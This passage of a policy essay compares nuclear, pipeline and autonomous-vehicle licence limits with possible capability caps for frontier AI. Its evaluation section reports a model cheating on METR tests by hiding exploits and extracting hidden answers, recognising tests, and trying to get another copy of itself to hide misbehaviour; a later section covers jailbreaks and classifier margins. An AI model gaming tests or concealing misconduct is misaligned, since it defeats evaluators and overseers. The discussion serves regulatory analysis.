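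The older calculation might have supported a higher limit. But in October 1996 Henry Myers, a member of the public, wrote to the NRC to ask why it had let the plant run even at 2,440 when the plant did not meet two requirements adopted after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the chairman's reply (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997). Any power to derate carries the risk that a regulator will choose a lower limit because a shutdown would be more disruptive, even though the owner has not met the rules at any level. In this case a later safety assessment supported the NRC's choice.

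In the same order, the NRC also lowered the maximum operating air pressure in the containment from 3 to 2 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. With a starting pressure of 2, the calculated peak in an accident was 54.8, just under the design limit of 55, which a starting pressure of 3 would have exceeded. The building had passed a test at 63, and an analysis by Sandia Laboratories put its strength at 96 or more, so the real margin was much wider than the licence calculation showed.

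Neither limit had an end date, so both would stay in force if the owner did nothing. The power limit would last until the NRC approved a new small-break analysis, specific to Maine Yankee and valid up to 2,700 megawatts. The pressure limit would last until the NRC approved a containment analysis that took account of changes to the plant since it was built. The owner had 30 days to give the NRC a timetable for both analyses. A senior NRC official could relax the terms earlier, but only if the owner showed good cause.

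The plant had been shut for refuelling and repairs since February 1995, so the order did not interrupt its output. During 1996 an independent assessment team found adequate safety margins at 2,440, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that the owner "did not demonstrate" that the plant could run safely at 2,700. The NRC's chairman attributed the plant's weaknesses to complacency and pressure to contain costs. In December the owner agreed not to restart without the NRC's consent, this time because of faults in cable separation and the testing of control circuits, according to *NRC Staff Issues Confirmatory Action Letter to Maine Yankee* (1996). On 6 August 1997 the company's board decided to close the plant permanently. It never returned to 2,700. The derating alone does not explain the closure, because it left the owner nine-tenths of the plant's output.

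### The orders of August 1973

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had limited ten reactors on a single day more than twenty years earlier. In 1972 its staff learned that uranium fuel pellets could shrink inside a working reactor, a process called fuel densification. Shrinkage can leave gaps in the column of pellets, which cause local spikes in power. It also widens the space between the pellets and the cladding, so heat escapes more slowly and the fuel holds more of it when an accident begins.

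Operators first saw fuel densification at Ginna, a pressurised water reactor, and then at other plants of that type. General Electric, which made boiling water reactors, at first told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the effect on its fuel would be negligible. The AEC's staff did not accept this. They had General Electric model densification, supplied assumptions for the company to use and reviewed the results. According to the AEC's *Further Operating Limits for Ten Boiling Water Reactors* (1973), the agency took its limits for the company's reactors from curves produced by General Electric's new calculations.

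While the staff was still at work, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the AEC for an emergency cut in power at nine plants. Its main evidence was two affidavits by an AEC staff member, filed in another case. The AEC refused on 6 August, saying that continued operation posed no undue risk while the study went on. On 24 August, the D.C. Circuit declined to reverse that decision (*Friends of the Earth v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that the mere suggestion of even a substantial hazard "does not compel the exercise of emergency power". Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the outcome but thought that the AEC should ideally hear opposing experts, with some cross-examination, when there was time.

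The AEC's staff issued its orders on the day of that ruling, eleven days before its deadline for the study. The agency could lawfully wait or act as soon as its staff was satisfied. Its power to lower a limit did not give outsiders a right to have it lowered. Two years after the ruling, the same court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut or derate twenty plants over a different complaint about emergency cooling, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

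Giambusso (1973), in *Fuel Densification*, sent the owner of the Monticello plant in Minnesota an order that limited heat and did not mention a percentage of total power. The rods in a fuel assembly could not average more than 11.5 kilowatts per foot at any height. Each individual rod was also limited to the design value of 17.5 minus a margin for power spikes, and that margin grew with height in the core. Using the AEC's densification model, General Electric had calculated that at 11.5 the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, the ceiling then in force, in the worst pipe break the plant had to withstand. The AEC's staff reviewed and accepted the analysis. The AEC sent the order on a Friday and wanted to hear by noon on Monday what the owner had done and how much power the plant could still produce.

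The effect on total power therefore differed between plants, and the AEC said only that output might fall at some or all of the ten. In a letter in the files of the Atomic Energy Commission (1973), the owner of Oyster Creek in New Jersey reported on the Monday that the plant was running at 1,754 megawatts thermal, 90.8% of its rated power. The owner's table showed that, with one type of fuel, the plant could still reach its full 1,930 megawatts if the power was spread evenly enough through the core. With the most uneven spread in the table, it could produce only 1,510 megawatts, about 78%. The AEC had capped the quantity that could damage the fuel, so an operator who managed the core well lost less output.

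These limits could also be revised. By December 1973 General Electric had changed its densification model, and the owner of the Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a higher heat limit based on that change.

### The legal steps

Several sections of the Atomic Energy Act let the NRC change a nuclear licence. Section 161 lets it issue orders and general rules to protect health and minimise danger, expressly including restrictions on the operation of facilities. Section 186 lets it revoke a licence for a material false statement, or if a report, an inspection or any other source reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the licence at the start. Section 187 allows the terms of every licence to be amended when Congress changes the act or the NRC changes its rules.

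Section 187 is the broadest of these provisions for changing a licence, but it works through new rules that apply to everyone. When the NRC issued an order to a single plant, Maine Yankee, it cited sections 161 and 186, among others, but not section 187. Section 161 already covers orders that restrict operation, so the NRC did not have to argue that its power to revoke a licence included a power to limit one, an argument that had failed for the FDA.

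A licence can also reserve the power to lower a limit. Monticello's licence was subject to all AEC rules, regulations and orders "now or hereinafter in effect", and the AEC cited that condition as part of its authority for the 1973 order. An owner who accepts such a term cannot easily claim that the licence guaranteed a fixed level of output.

Under an NRC regulation, 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC serves the licence holder with an order describing the violation or hazard and the proposed change. The holder normally has 20 days to answer and to demand a hearing. Section 189 of the act also entitles other people to a hearing if the change may affect their interests. The NRC can put the order into effect at once and hold the hearing afterwards if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful. The holder may then ask the presiding officer to suspend the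 immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

The NRC used a quicker form of order for Maine Yankee. On 22 December 1995 the owner promised in writing to stay at or below 2,440 megawatts. The NRC then issued a confirmatory order, which made that promise binding, with immediate effect. By consenting, the owner gave up its right to a hearing. Other people had 20 days to request one, but only on whether the order should stand. The D.C. Circuit had allowed the NRC to limit hearings this way in *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), so someone who wanted a stricter limit could not use the hearing to demand it.

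The binding limit came 30 days after the first allegation. The owner's cooperation made that possible, but it was in a weak position because its plant was shut, the NRC had told it at a public meeting that the analysis did not support 2,700, and the NRC could have issued an order without its agreement.

The Administrative Procedure Act also protects licence holders in every field. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance before it withdraws, suspends, revokes or annuls a licence. The agency may skip this step if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. If a regulator found that an AI developer's classifier let through too many exploit requests, the developer could use this chance to repair it before the regulator imposed a cap.

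It is arguable whether this protection covers a partial limit. Section 558(c) does not mention the "limitation" or "modification" of a licence, although the act's definition of licensing includes both words. An agency could say that a cap only modifies the licence and so needs no advance notice. A developer would reply that losing permission to run at the higher level is a suspension of part of the licence. The Maine Yankee order helps the developer, because the NRC wrote that it "suspended" the authority to operate at 2,700. But the NRC had also made a finding about public safety, so the outcome there did not depend on whether the protection covers partial limits. A careful AI regulator would give notice whenever it lacked evidence for a similar finding.

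### The backfit rule and adequate protection

An owner who has built a nuclear plant to one set of requirements can lose a lot of money if the regulator keeps adding others. The NRC's backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits such additions. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or operating procedures that results from a new or altered requirement or from a new interpretation of an old one. In general, the NRC may impose a backfit only if its analysis shows that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs, including the plant's downtime.

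The NRC does not need such a cost analysis to bring a plant into compliance with its licence, existing rules or the owner's written commitments. It also does not need one to make a change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, or to redefine what level of protection is adequate. If several measures would provide adequate protection, the owner may ordinarily choose among them, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to make the choice itself.

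In 1985 the NRC adopted a version of its backfit rule that appeared to let it weigh costs in every backfit decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit read the Atomic Energy Act as creating two levels of protection. The NRC must ensure adequate protection whatever it costs the owner. It may also require more than that, and may consider costs only when it does so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because its text did not separate the two levels. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to separate them, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

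Adequate protection allows some risk, and the NRC has never reduced it to a formula. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the lack of a formula in the second case, but the court let the NRC decide case by case what is adequate. This flexibility helps a regulator facing an unfamiliar hazard, but it also makes the most important question, whether the owner's costs count at all, depend on how the regulator interprets "adequate protection".

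Maine Yankee's derating raised no difficulty under the rule because the order procedure exempts changes the owner has consented to, and the owner's analysis had failed to comply with an existing rule on emergency cooling. It would be harder to lower the limit if a plant met every requirement but new research showed a risk nobody had considered. The NRC would then have to find that the plant no longer provided adequate protection, or show that a lower limit was worth the lost electricity.

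That harder case is more likely for AI, because elicitation methods improve after release. Suppose a developer met every test in its licence, and a year later outside researchers got the same model to break into systems that it had failed to attack before. Under a statute modelled on the nuclear rules, the regulator could limit the model without considering lost revenue if it found that the safeguards no longer gave adequate protection. For a smaller risk, it would have to weigh the benefit of the limit against the cost to the developer and its customers. The NRC can presume that a plant that follows its detailed regulations is adequately safe. A new AI regulator would have no such rules, so it would have to define "adequate protection" through its early decisions.

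The nuclear procedures may change. Power Magazine reports that a rule the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 would affect Parts 2 and 50 of its regulations, which contain the order procedure and the backfit rule.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could lower Maine Yankee's permitted power in two sentences because the plant's licence specified a maximum. Owners also need the NRC's approval to raise that maximum, and the commission's *Power Uprates* reports 171 approved increases by January 2022. Frontier models have no federal licence, so there is no permitted capability level for a regulator to lower.

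A future AI licence would need several numerical limits, such as on the number of subagents and the length of an unsupervised run. Judging by the Oyster Creek figures, at least one should probably limit something close to the harm itself. A licence might, for instance, cap the share of exploit requests that the model may complete for ordinary users in a specified test. Astra's default figure of 2.4% is a result of that kind. The developer could then choose how to stay within the limit, as Oyster Creek's owner could by spreading the power more evenly.

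The NRC could limit Maine Yankee's power without proving that the plant was dangerous at 2,700 megawatts, because the burden of proof was on the owner. The owner's analysis had to show that the plant was safe at full licensed power plus a small margin for measurement error, and it did not. No federal statute requires OpenAI to prove to a regulator that Astra is safe at the level of capability the company sells. Without such a duty, a flaw in the company's evaluation would leave the regulator with less evidence and no grounds for a cap. The regulator would have to demonstrate the danger itself, probably with less access to the model than the company has.

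A system card also differs from a reactor's safety analysis. The safety analysis is meant to show that a plant can run at a stated power without harm, so if the analysis fails, the plant can lose permission to run at that power. Much of Astra's card reports how capable the model is. If weak elicitation made those results too low, the model would be more dangerous than the card suggests, but discovering the error would not show what level is safe. The NRC could return to an older power level supported by accepted calculations. An AI regulator could look for a similar fallback in an earlier configuration of the model, provided the developer had tested it properly and the same flaw did not affect those tests.

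Federal law on frontier models also lacks a reserved power to amend licences. Such a power can make a regulator more willing to approve a product. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence for the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts, although stricter cooling criteria, still undecided, might later require the reactor's power limit to be lowered. The environmental study had assumed full power, and the court thought it too speculative to predict the costs and benefits of partial power, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). An AI regulator that could not amend a licence later would have to try to predict every future method of misuse before approving a system, or refuse to approve it.

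A confirmatory order would be the easiest part of this regime to apply to AI, because developers already announce limits on their own models. OpenAI could promise to keep Astra's exploit-writing restricted to vetted defenders, much as Maine Yankee's owner promised to run its reactor at no more than 2,440 megawatts thermal. But the NRC could make the owner's promise binding only because it already had power over the licence, and no federal agency has such power over OpenAI.

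## Deriving a limit from a developer's evaluation

When the NRC lowered Maine Yankee's power, it could use the figure in the plant's original licence. A regulator that caps an AI model for the first time has no earlier figure and must work one out from test results, most of them the developer's own. It must also be able to explain to the developer why, for example, the cap allows eight helper agents rather than twelve.

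### Threshold, measurement and margin

Calculating the limit requires three quantities. Measured capability is the result of a test, such as the share of attacks a model completes or the length of task it can handle. The harm threshold is the capability level at which the expected harm becomes unacceptable. The margin for error is the gap the regulator leaves between the limit and the threshold in case the measurement is wrong.

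A developer's evaluation provides a measurement of the model's capability and some evidence of how wrong that measurement might be, but it cannot determine the harm threshold. That threshold depends on who might misuse the model, how well their targets can defend themselves and how much risk the public should bear. OpenAI set its own threshold when it defined its Critical level, but under a licensing law the legislature or the regulator would have to set one.

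The following formula is only an illustration, and no agency uses it for AI:

cap = harm threshold ÷ safety factor

safety factor = highest plausible capability ÷ measured capability

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test, and the testers think its true capability could be as high as 75. The safety factor is then 1.5. If harm becomes unacceptable at a true capability of 60, the cap is a score of 40, because a model that scores 40 on this test might really be at 60. The developer would have to restrict the model until it scored 40 or less. With a perfect test, the factor would be 1 and the cap would equal the threshold.

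The formula allows for errors in measuring the model but not for a mistake about the threshold itself. The history of one oil pipeline shows how serious such a mistake can be.

### The 20% pressure cut for pipelines

Section 60112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Transportation to restrict the use of a pipeline after finding it hazardous, with notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the decision. In an emergency, the Secretary can issue the order first and hold the hearing later. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Transportation Department, exercises this power, and after a failure it commonly orders the operator to run at no more than 80% of the earlier pressure.

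The Keystone oil pipeline burst near Kathryn, North Dakota, on 8 April 2025 and spilled about 3,500 barrels into a field. According to PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026), the pressure was 1,252 pounds per square inch (psi) when the pipe burst. PHMSA issued an order three days later. When the operator, South Bow, restarted the repaired line on 16 April, the limit was 1,000 psi, or about 80% of the pressure at failure. The order also lowered the limit on other sections with the same diameter, seam type and manufacturing characteristics.

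In the formula's terms, PHMSA used a safety factor of 1.25. It applied the factor to the pressure at which the pipe had just burst, so it had direct evidence of where the harm began.

PHMSA also relies on a 20% pressure cut when an operator finds a defect before anything breaks. In a rule it proposed in July 2026, *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines*, PHMSA defends the cut as a default that operators can apply quickly and with little calculation, though it may sometimes be larger than necessary. An operator with better information could instead calculate the pressure at which the damaged pipe would fail and multiply it by a design factor, a fraction that builds in a margin. This method is almost the same as the illustrative formula.

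The proposal would abolish a weaker option for gas pipelines, which lets operators divide the predicted failure pressure by 1.1. Suppose a line may run at 1,000 psi and engineers predict that a damaged section will fail at 1,100. Dividing by 1.1 gives 1,000, so this safety factor would not require the operator to reduce the pressure at all. Multiplying by a design factor of 0.72 instead would give 792 psi, close to the 800 psi that the default cut would give.

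The Keystone pipeline was already operating with a safety margin when it burst. According to the design figures, the steel should have begun to deform permanently at about 1,800 psi. The ordinary rule allowed 72% of that pressure, or 1,296 psi. A special permit with 51 conditions had raised the limit to 80%, or 1,440 psi, until PHMSA reimposed the 72% limit after an earlier rupture in Kansas. The pipe then failed at 1,252 psi, below the reduced limit.

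A crack formed along a pipe's badly aligned seam during transport, before the pipeline opened in 2010. Over 15 years, it grew through 79% of the pipe wall. The operators inspected the line five times between 2020 and 2023, including three times with crack-detection tools, but missed the crack. It had lowered the pipe's burst pressure by more than the margin allowed for. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it set a harm threshold assuming that hospitals had fixed a software flaw when many had not.

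### The 2% margin in reactor analysis

The NRC uses a much smaller margin for reactor power. Under eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, an owner who calculates whether emergency cooling would protect the core must assume that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. A plant that passes the calculation at 102 units of power may therefore be licensed for 100. Operators calculate thermal power partly from the flow of water into the reactor or its steam generators, so a faulty flow reading gives them the wrong power.

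The NRC's predecessor adopted the 2% figure in 1974 after a long formal hearing. When the NRC reviewed the record in 2000, it could not find a reason for the number. The rule referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the margin might also cover other uncertainties. In *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the NRC concluded from the rule's history that the margin covered only errors in measuring power. It then let owners use a smaller margin if they proved that their instruments were more accurate.

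The NRC calls the result a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate, an increase of less than 2% in permitted power that comes from measuring reactor power more accurately. After the owner of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania reduced this uncertainty, the NRC raised the limit for each of two reactors from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts thermal. A cooling analysis at 102% of the old limit would have assumed 4,030 megawatts, so the margin between the permitted power and the analyzed power shrank from 79 megawatts to about 14.

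An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by setting a generous default margin and stating which errors each part of it covers. A developer could then earn a looser cap with better tests. If the regulator did not record its reasons for the margin, it would later face the NRC's problem of deciding whether better evidence on one kind of error justified a smaller one.

The regulator would also have to check any claim of better measurement. Exelon used an ultrasonic flow meter at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The plants have identical reactors, yet Byron appeared able to produce more power. According to a report in the NRC's files, a long investigation showed that the meter gave incorrect data and that all four reactors had exceeded their licensed power. The highest reached 102.6% of its licensed power, more than the cooling analysis normally assumes.

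In January 2004, the NRC approved an increase in thermal power at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the owner asked to return to 1,500 that May, before using the increase, because the manufacturer had warned of possible inaccuracies in the same type of meter. In 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of the technical report behind the manufacturer's Crossflow meter, saying the company had not shown that the meter could consistently achieve its stated accuracy.

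The NRC found that the plants had nonetheless operated safely. The cooling analysis contains other cautious assumptions, including a 20% addition to the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown. The NRC estimated that a 1% change in power alters the peak fuel temperature by about 15°F, while experiments suggested that the cautious assumptions together had added hundreds of degrees to the calculated temperature. An AI cap would have less evidence to support it, because no comparable research shows how much a given error in a capability test changes the harm.

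Byron and Braidwood later got a power increase by legitimate means. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* reports that the NRC allowed each plant a 1.6% increase based on more accurate flow measurements.

### A worked example with GPT-5.6 Sol

Measurement error is much larger in AI. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to Astra. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

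GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

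METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure. METR also calculated estimates with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The table applies two possible rules to the three estimates. One sets the cap at 80% of measured capability, by analogy with the pipeline cut. The other uses the illustrative formula with a harm threshold of 80 hours, or two working weeks, chosen only for this example. The upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval serves as the highest plausible capability.

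| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Cap at 80% of the estimate | Safety factor | Cap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 9 hours | 3.5 | 23 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 57 hours | 161 | 30 minutes |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given | over 216 hours | unknown | unknown |

A cap at 80% of the estimate moves from 9 hours to more than 216 hours, at least 24 times as high, although the model and its answers are the same. The cap also moves in the wrong direction, becoming looser the more capable the model appears. The percentage cut made sense for Keystone because the pipe had failed at the measured pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon does not show where harm begins.

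The formula's results are just as unstable. If cheating counts as failure, the model's horizon of 11.3 hours is well under the 23-hour cap, and OpenAI would not have to restrict anything. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the cap falls to half an hour, and OpenAI would have to reduce the model's horizon by more than 99%. If cheating counts as success, the model is far over the threshold even before any margin is applied, but nobody can calculate the margin.

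METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it without data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A harm threshold of 80 hours is far beyond what such a test can measure well, so a regulator would need many more long tasks before using it.

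How a regulator counts cheating should depend on the harm it wants to prevent. A model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill relevant to cyberattacks, and scoring the attempt as zero would hide that. But a stolen answer is poor evidence that a model could do AI research without people. METR's standard method is sensible for measuring honest work, but a regulator should check that it suits each risk before adopting it.

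METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. It did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Such reasoning can support a finding that a model is above or below a threshold, but it is a weak basis for choosing between a cap of 9 hours and one of 23.

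### Why the developer's figure may be wrong

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation, such as poor instructions or too few attempts, can make it look less capable. METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of its tasks can change how often a model cheats, so even a careful tester influences the result.

The Keystone inspections resemble weak elicitation because they checked for signs of a crack without putting extra stress on the pipe. PHMSA notes that the operators could have filled the line with water and briefly raised the pressure to slightly above the steel's rated strength, which might have exposed weaknesses the inspection tools missed. The closest equivalent for AI is to have skilled attackers work with the model for days, with its safeguards off and every useful tool available.

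A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR did not report that the model had deliberately underperformed, but a model that can recognise a test could do this, which would make its measured capability too low. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

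METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and shared it. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner test result is therefore not always better evidence for a regulator. METR adds that testing before release cannot settle the matter, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

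Finally, a correct figure can become outdated, because a customer could give the same model better tools or more helper agents months after release. The formula can allow for this. If the regulator expected new tools to double GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before the next test, it would double the safety factor from 3.5 to 7. The cap would fall from 23 hours to about 11, roughly what METR measured when it counted cheating as failure.

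Tests also improve, so a cap based on a developer's evaluation should have a date for retesting, and the regulator should bring that date forward when a much better test appears. The mill made Keystone's faulty pipe between May and September 2008, and that October the industry adopted a standard that limits the misalignment of weld beads in such pipe to 3 millimetres. The failed section had a misalignment of 3.7 millimetres. It also breached the buyer's stricter specification, but the mill's inspectors did not notice.

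### What developers would gain by reporting high or low

Developers currently have a commercial reason to report high capability, because customers and investors want capable models. Once a legal limit is based on the reported figure, the developer's incentive depends on how the limit is set. A developer would benefit from a high figure if the cap were a percentage of measured capability, but would prefer a low figure under a fixed harm threshold, because a model that measures below the threshold escapes restriction.

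The developer could run shorter tests, provide fewer tools or treat cheating in whatever way suited it best, all without falsifying anything, and each choice might be defensible by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules based on dangerous capabilities discourage developers from looking for those capabilities, and their objection applies fully here.

A safety factor that grows with uncertainty partly answers this objection. A developer that tests less gets a lower figure but also a wider range of plausible values, and so a stricter cap. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper end of 5 hours 50 minutes. Dividing the upper end by the estimate gives a safety factor of about 2.2. If the regulator's default factor were 5 and the harm threshold were again 80 hours, a developer with no good measurement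 would face a cap of 16 hours, while one with a measurement as precise as METR's would face a cap of 37 hours.

This works only if the developer cannot choose the range. A company could repeat one narrow test many times and report a precise result that leaves out the error from weak elicitation. The regulator would have to decide which sources of error count and require the developer to prove that a smaller factor is justified, as Appendix K does for reactor owners. It could also compare the company's filing with its advertising, since a developer that tells customers its agent can manage a week's work would struggle to defend a filing of six hours.

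### What independent replication adds

If a second team repeats an evaluation, the regulator learns how much the result depends on who ran it. Exelon discovered the faulty flow meter because two plants that should have matched did not. A large difference between a developer's figure and an outside tester's would likewise reveal a problem, even before anyone knew which figure was wrong. The difference would also be a better basis for the safety factor than the developer's own error estimate.

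Replication with the same method can repeat the same mistake. Two teams that use METR's tasks would both have little data on work that takes more than 16 hours, and a model that recognises one team's test would probably recognise the other's. Keystone's operators inspected the pipeline repeatedly, mainly with ultrasonic tools, and still missed the crack. A second evaluation is more useful if it uses different tasks or a different kind of evidence, such as records of how customers use the model.

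The tester's independence also matters. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions and that it understood the review to be about confidentiality. But it also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Some legislators have proposed licensed independent evaluators, who could work under a duty to the regulator instead.

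Government testers could provide another check. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its most advanced models so that they could run their own capability evaluations and test its safeguards before release. This promise is voluntary, so a regulator that relied on replication to set a cap would need a legal right to access the model, including versions with the safeguards switched off.

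### Turning a capability figure into an enforceable limit

Nobody can measure a model's time horizon while customers are using it, so a cap has to restrict something that the developer can control and an inspector can check, such as the length of a run, the available tools or the class of user. Regulators of other machines do the same. A reactor's licence limits its power because no one can measure in advance how hot the fuel would become in an accident. PHMSA's order for Keystone required the operator to measure the 1,000 psi at the outlet of the Fort Ransom pumping station.

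A time horizon of 23 hours refers to work that would take a person 23 hours, and a model might do the same work in far less time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon does not measure how long a model runs, so it would be a mistake to turn it into a rule that no run may last more than 23 hours.

The regulator could find the right limit by having the developer test several restricted versions of the product. In a hypothetical example, the formula gives a cap of 23 hours, and the model's measured time horizon is 60 hours with web access and 64 helper agents, 30 hours with web access and eight agents, and 18 hours with eight agents and no web access. Only the last version is under the cap. The regulator would then order the developer to offer at most eight agents and no web access, and would not need to specify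 a time horizon in the order. In practice, each version would need its own safety factor.

A limit on users, by contrast, changes the harm threshold and leaves the model's capability unchanged. A capability that is unacceptable for anonymous customers may be acceptable for vetted security teams, who are less likely to misuse it and can repair the flaws they find. The regulator could therefore set two thresholds for one model and derive a separate cap from each. OpenAI already does something similar with Daybreak Blue, though it has not published a formula.

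### The safety margin in a classifier

A classifier limits capability by blocking individual requests, so its margin consists of the probably harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic uses this method for Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers can miss a dangerous cybersecurity request, and users can sometimes bypass them with techniques known as jailbreaks.

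Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that it knows are likely to be benign. This margin is much larger for Fable 5 than it was for any earlier Anthropic model at launch. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the block usually unlocks only the harmless requests inside the margin, or ambiguous ones such as a search for vulnerabilities, which could serve defence or attack. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, would defeat the margin. Anthropic had not found one for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but it thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

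Anthropic expected the larger margin to frustrate ordinary users and accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. A further classifier, added in June 2026, blocks one reported bypass technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so users still get an answer.

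When harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the margin blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier would stop about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one request could lead to and how much the other 100 users lose. Anthropic published its 99% figure without a matching rate for harmless requests, and a regulator would need both to judge whether the margin was too large.

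A regulator could cap the share of harmful requests that a classifier misses in a specified test and let the developer choose the size of the margin. A developer with a poor classifier would have to block many harmless requests to meet the limit. With a more accurate one, it could block fewer of them and still comply, much as a reactor owner with a better flow meter may run at higher power.

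## Permits for automated vehicles

An automated vehicle is an AI system that needs a public authority's permission before it can operate. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), prohibits running a motor vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as state law and the DMV permit. The DMV therefore starts from a prohibition that it can lift in part, which no regulator of frontier models can do.

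In one case, the California legislature set the limits itself. The Vehicle Code's *Section 38755* (2023) lets a transport agency in Contra Costa County test vehicles that have no steering wheel, pedals or driver, but only in a designated business park and on part of a former naval weapons station, and only below 35 miles per hour. A legislature cannot write such a clause for every fleet, so for most vehicles the first limit comes from the manufacturer's own application.

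### The manufacturer's declared domain

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains its current rules for commercial use. A manufacturer must identify its vehicle's operational design domain and certify that it designed the vehicle to be incapable of driving itself outside that domain. It must also list the weather, traffic and types of road that the vehicle cannot handle reliably, and explain what the vehicle will do if it encounters them.

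These declarations can be narrow. In September 2021, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received a deployment permit for parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and in weather no worse than light rain or fog.

The manufacturer supports its declaration with its own tests. A maker of ordinary cars must drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one. Up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles can come from other states if the conditions there are the same or comparable. The manufacturer reports collisions, hard braking and system failures from its tests, and describes its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The safety case must cover "artificial intelligence safety".

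According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), a manufacturer must explain how its evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, because the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case. The DMV also acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each manufacturer states which standards and methods it used.

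The developer runs this evaluation, but it has legal consequences that a system card lacks. Someone must sign each report under penalty of perjury. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit over incorrect or misleading information, and it can act immediately on a misrepresentation about safety.

The DMV can also permit less than the manufacturer asks for. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019), it must approve an application once it finds from the tests that the vehicles are safe. But for vehicles that can operate without a driver, it may add any requirement it considers necessary for safety, including a person in the driver's seat. A company could therefore test a car without a driver and still receive permission to use it only with one.

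After the DMV approves a domain, the manufacturer needs further approval to add areas, types of road or hours of operation. For most vehicles, that means another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The rule on speed is looser, because a manufacturer must apply only for increases of more than 15 miles per hour. Under that rule, a car approved for 30 miles per hour could go to 45 without an application, although its energy in a collision would be 2.25 times as high. An AI regulator that allowed small changes to a limit without review would need to check that they added only a little danger.

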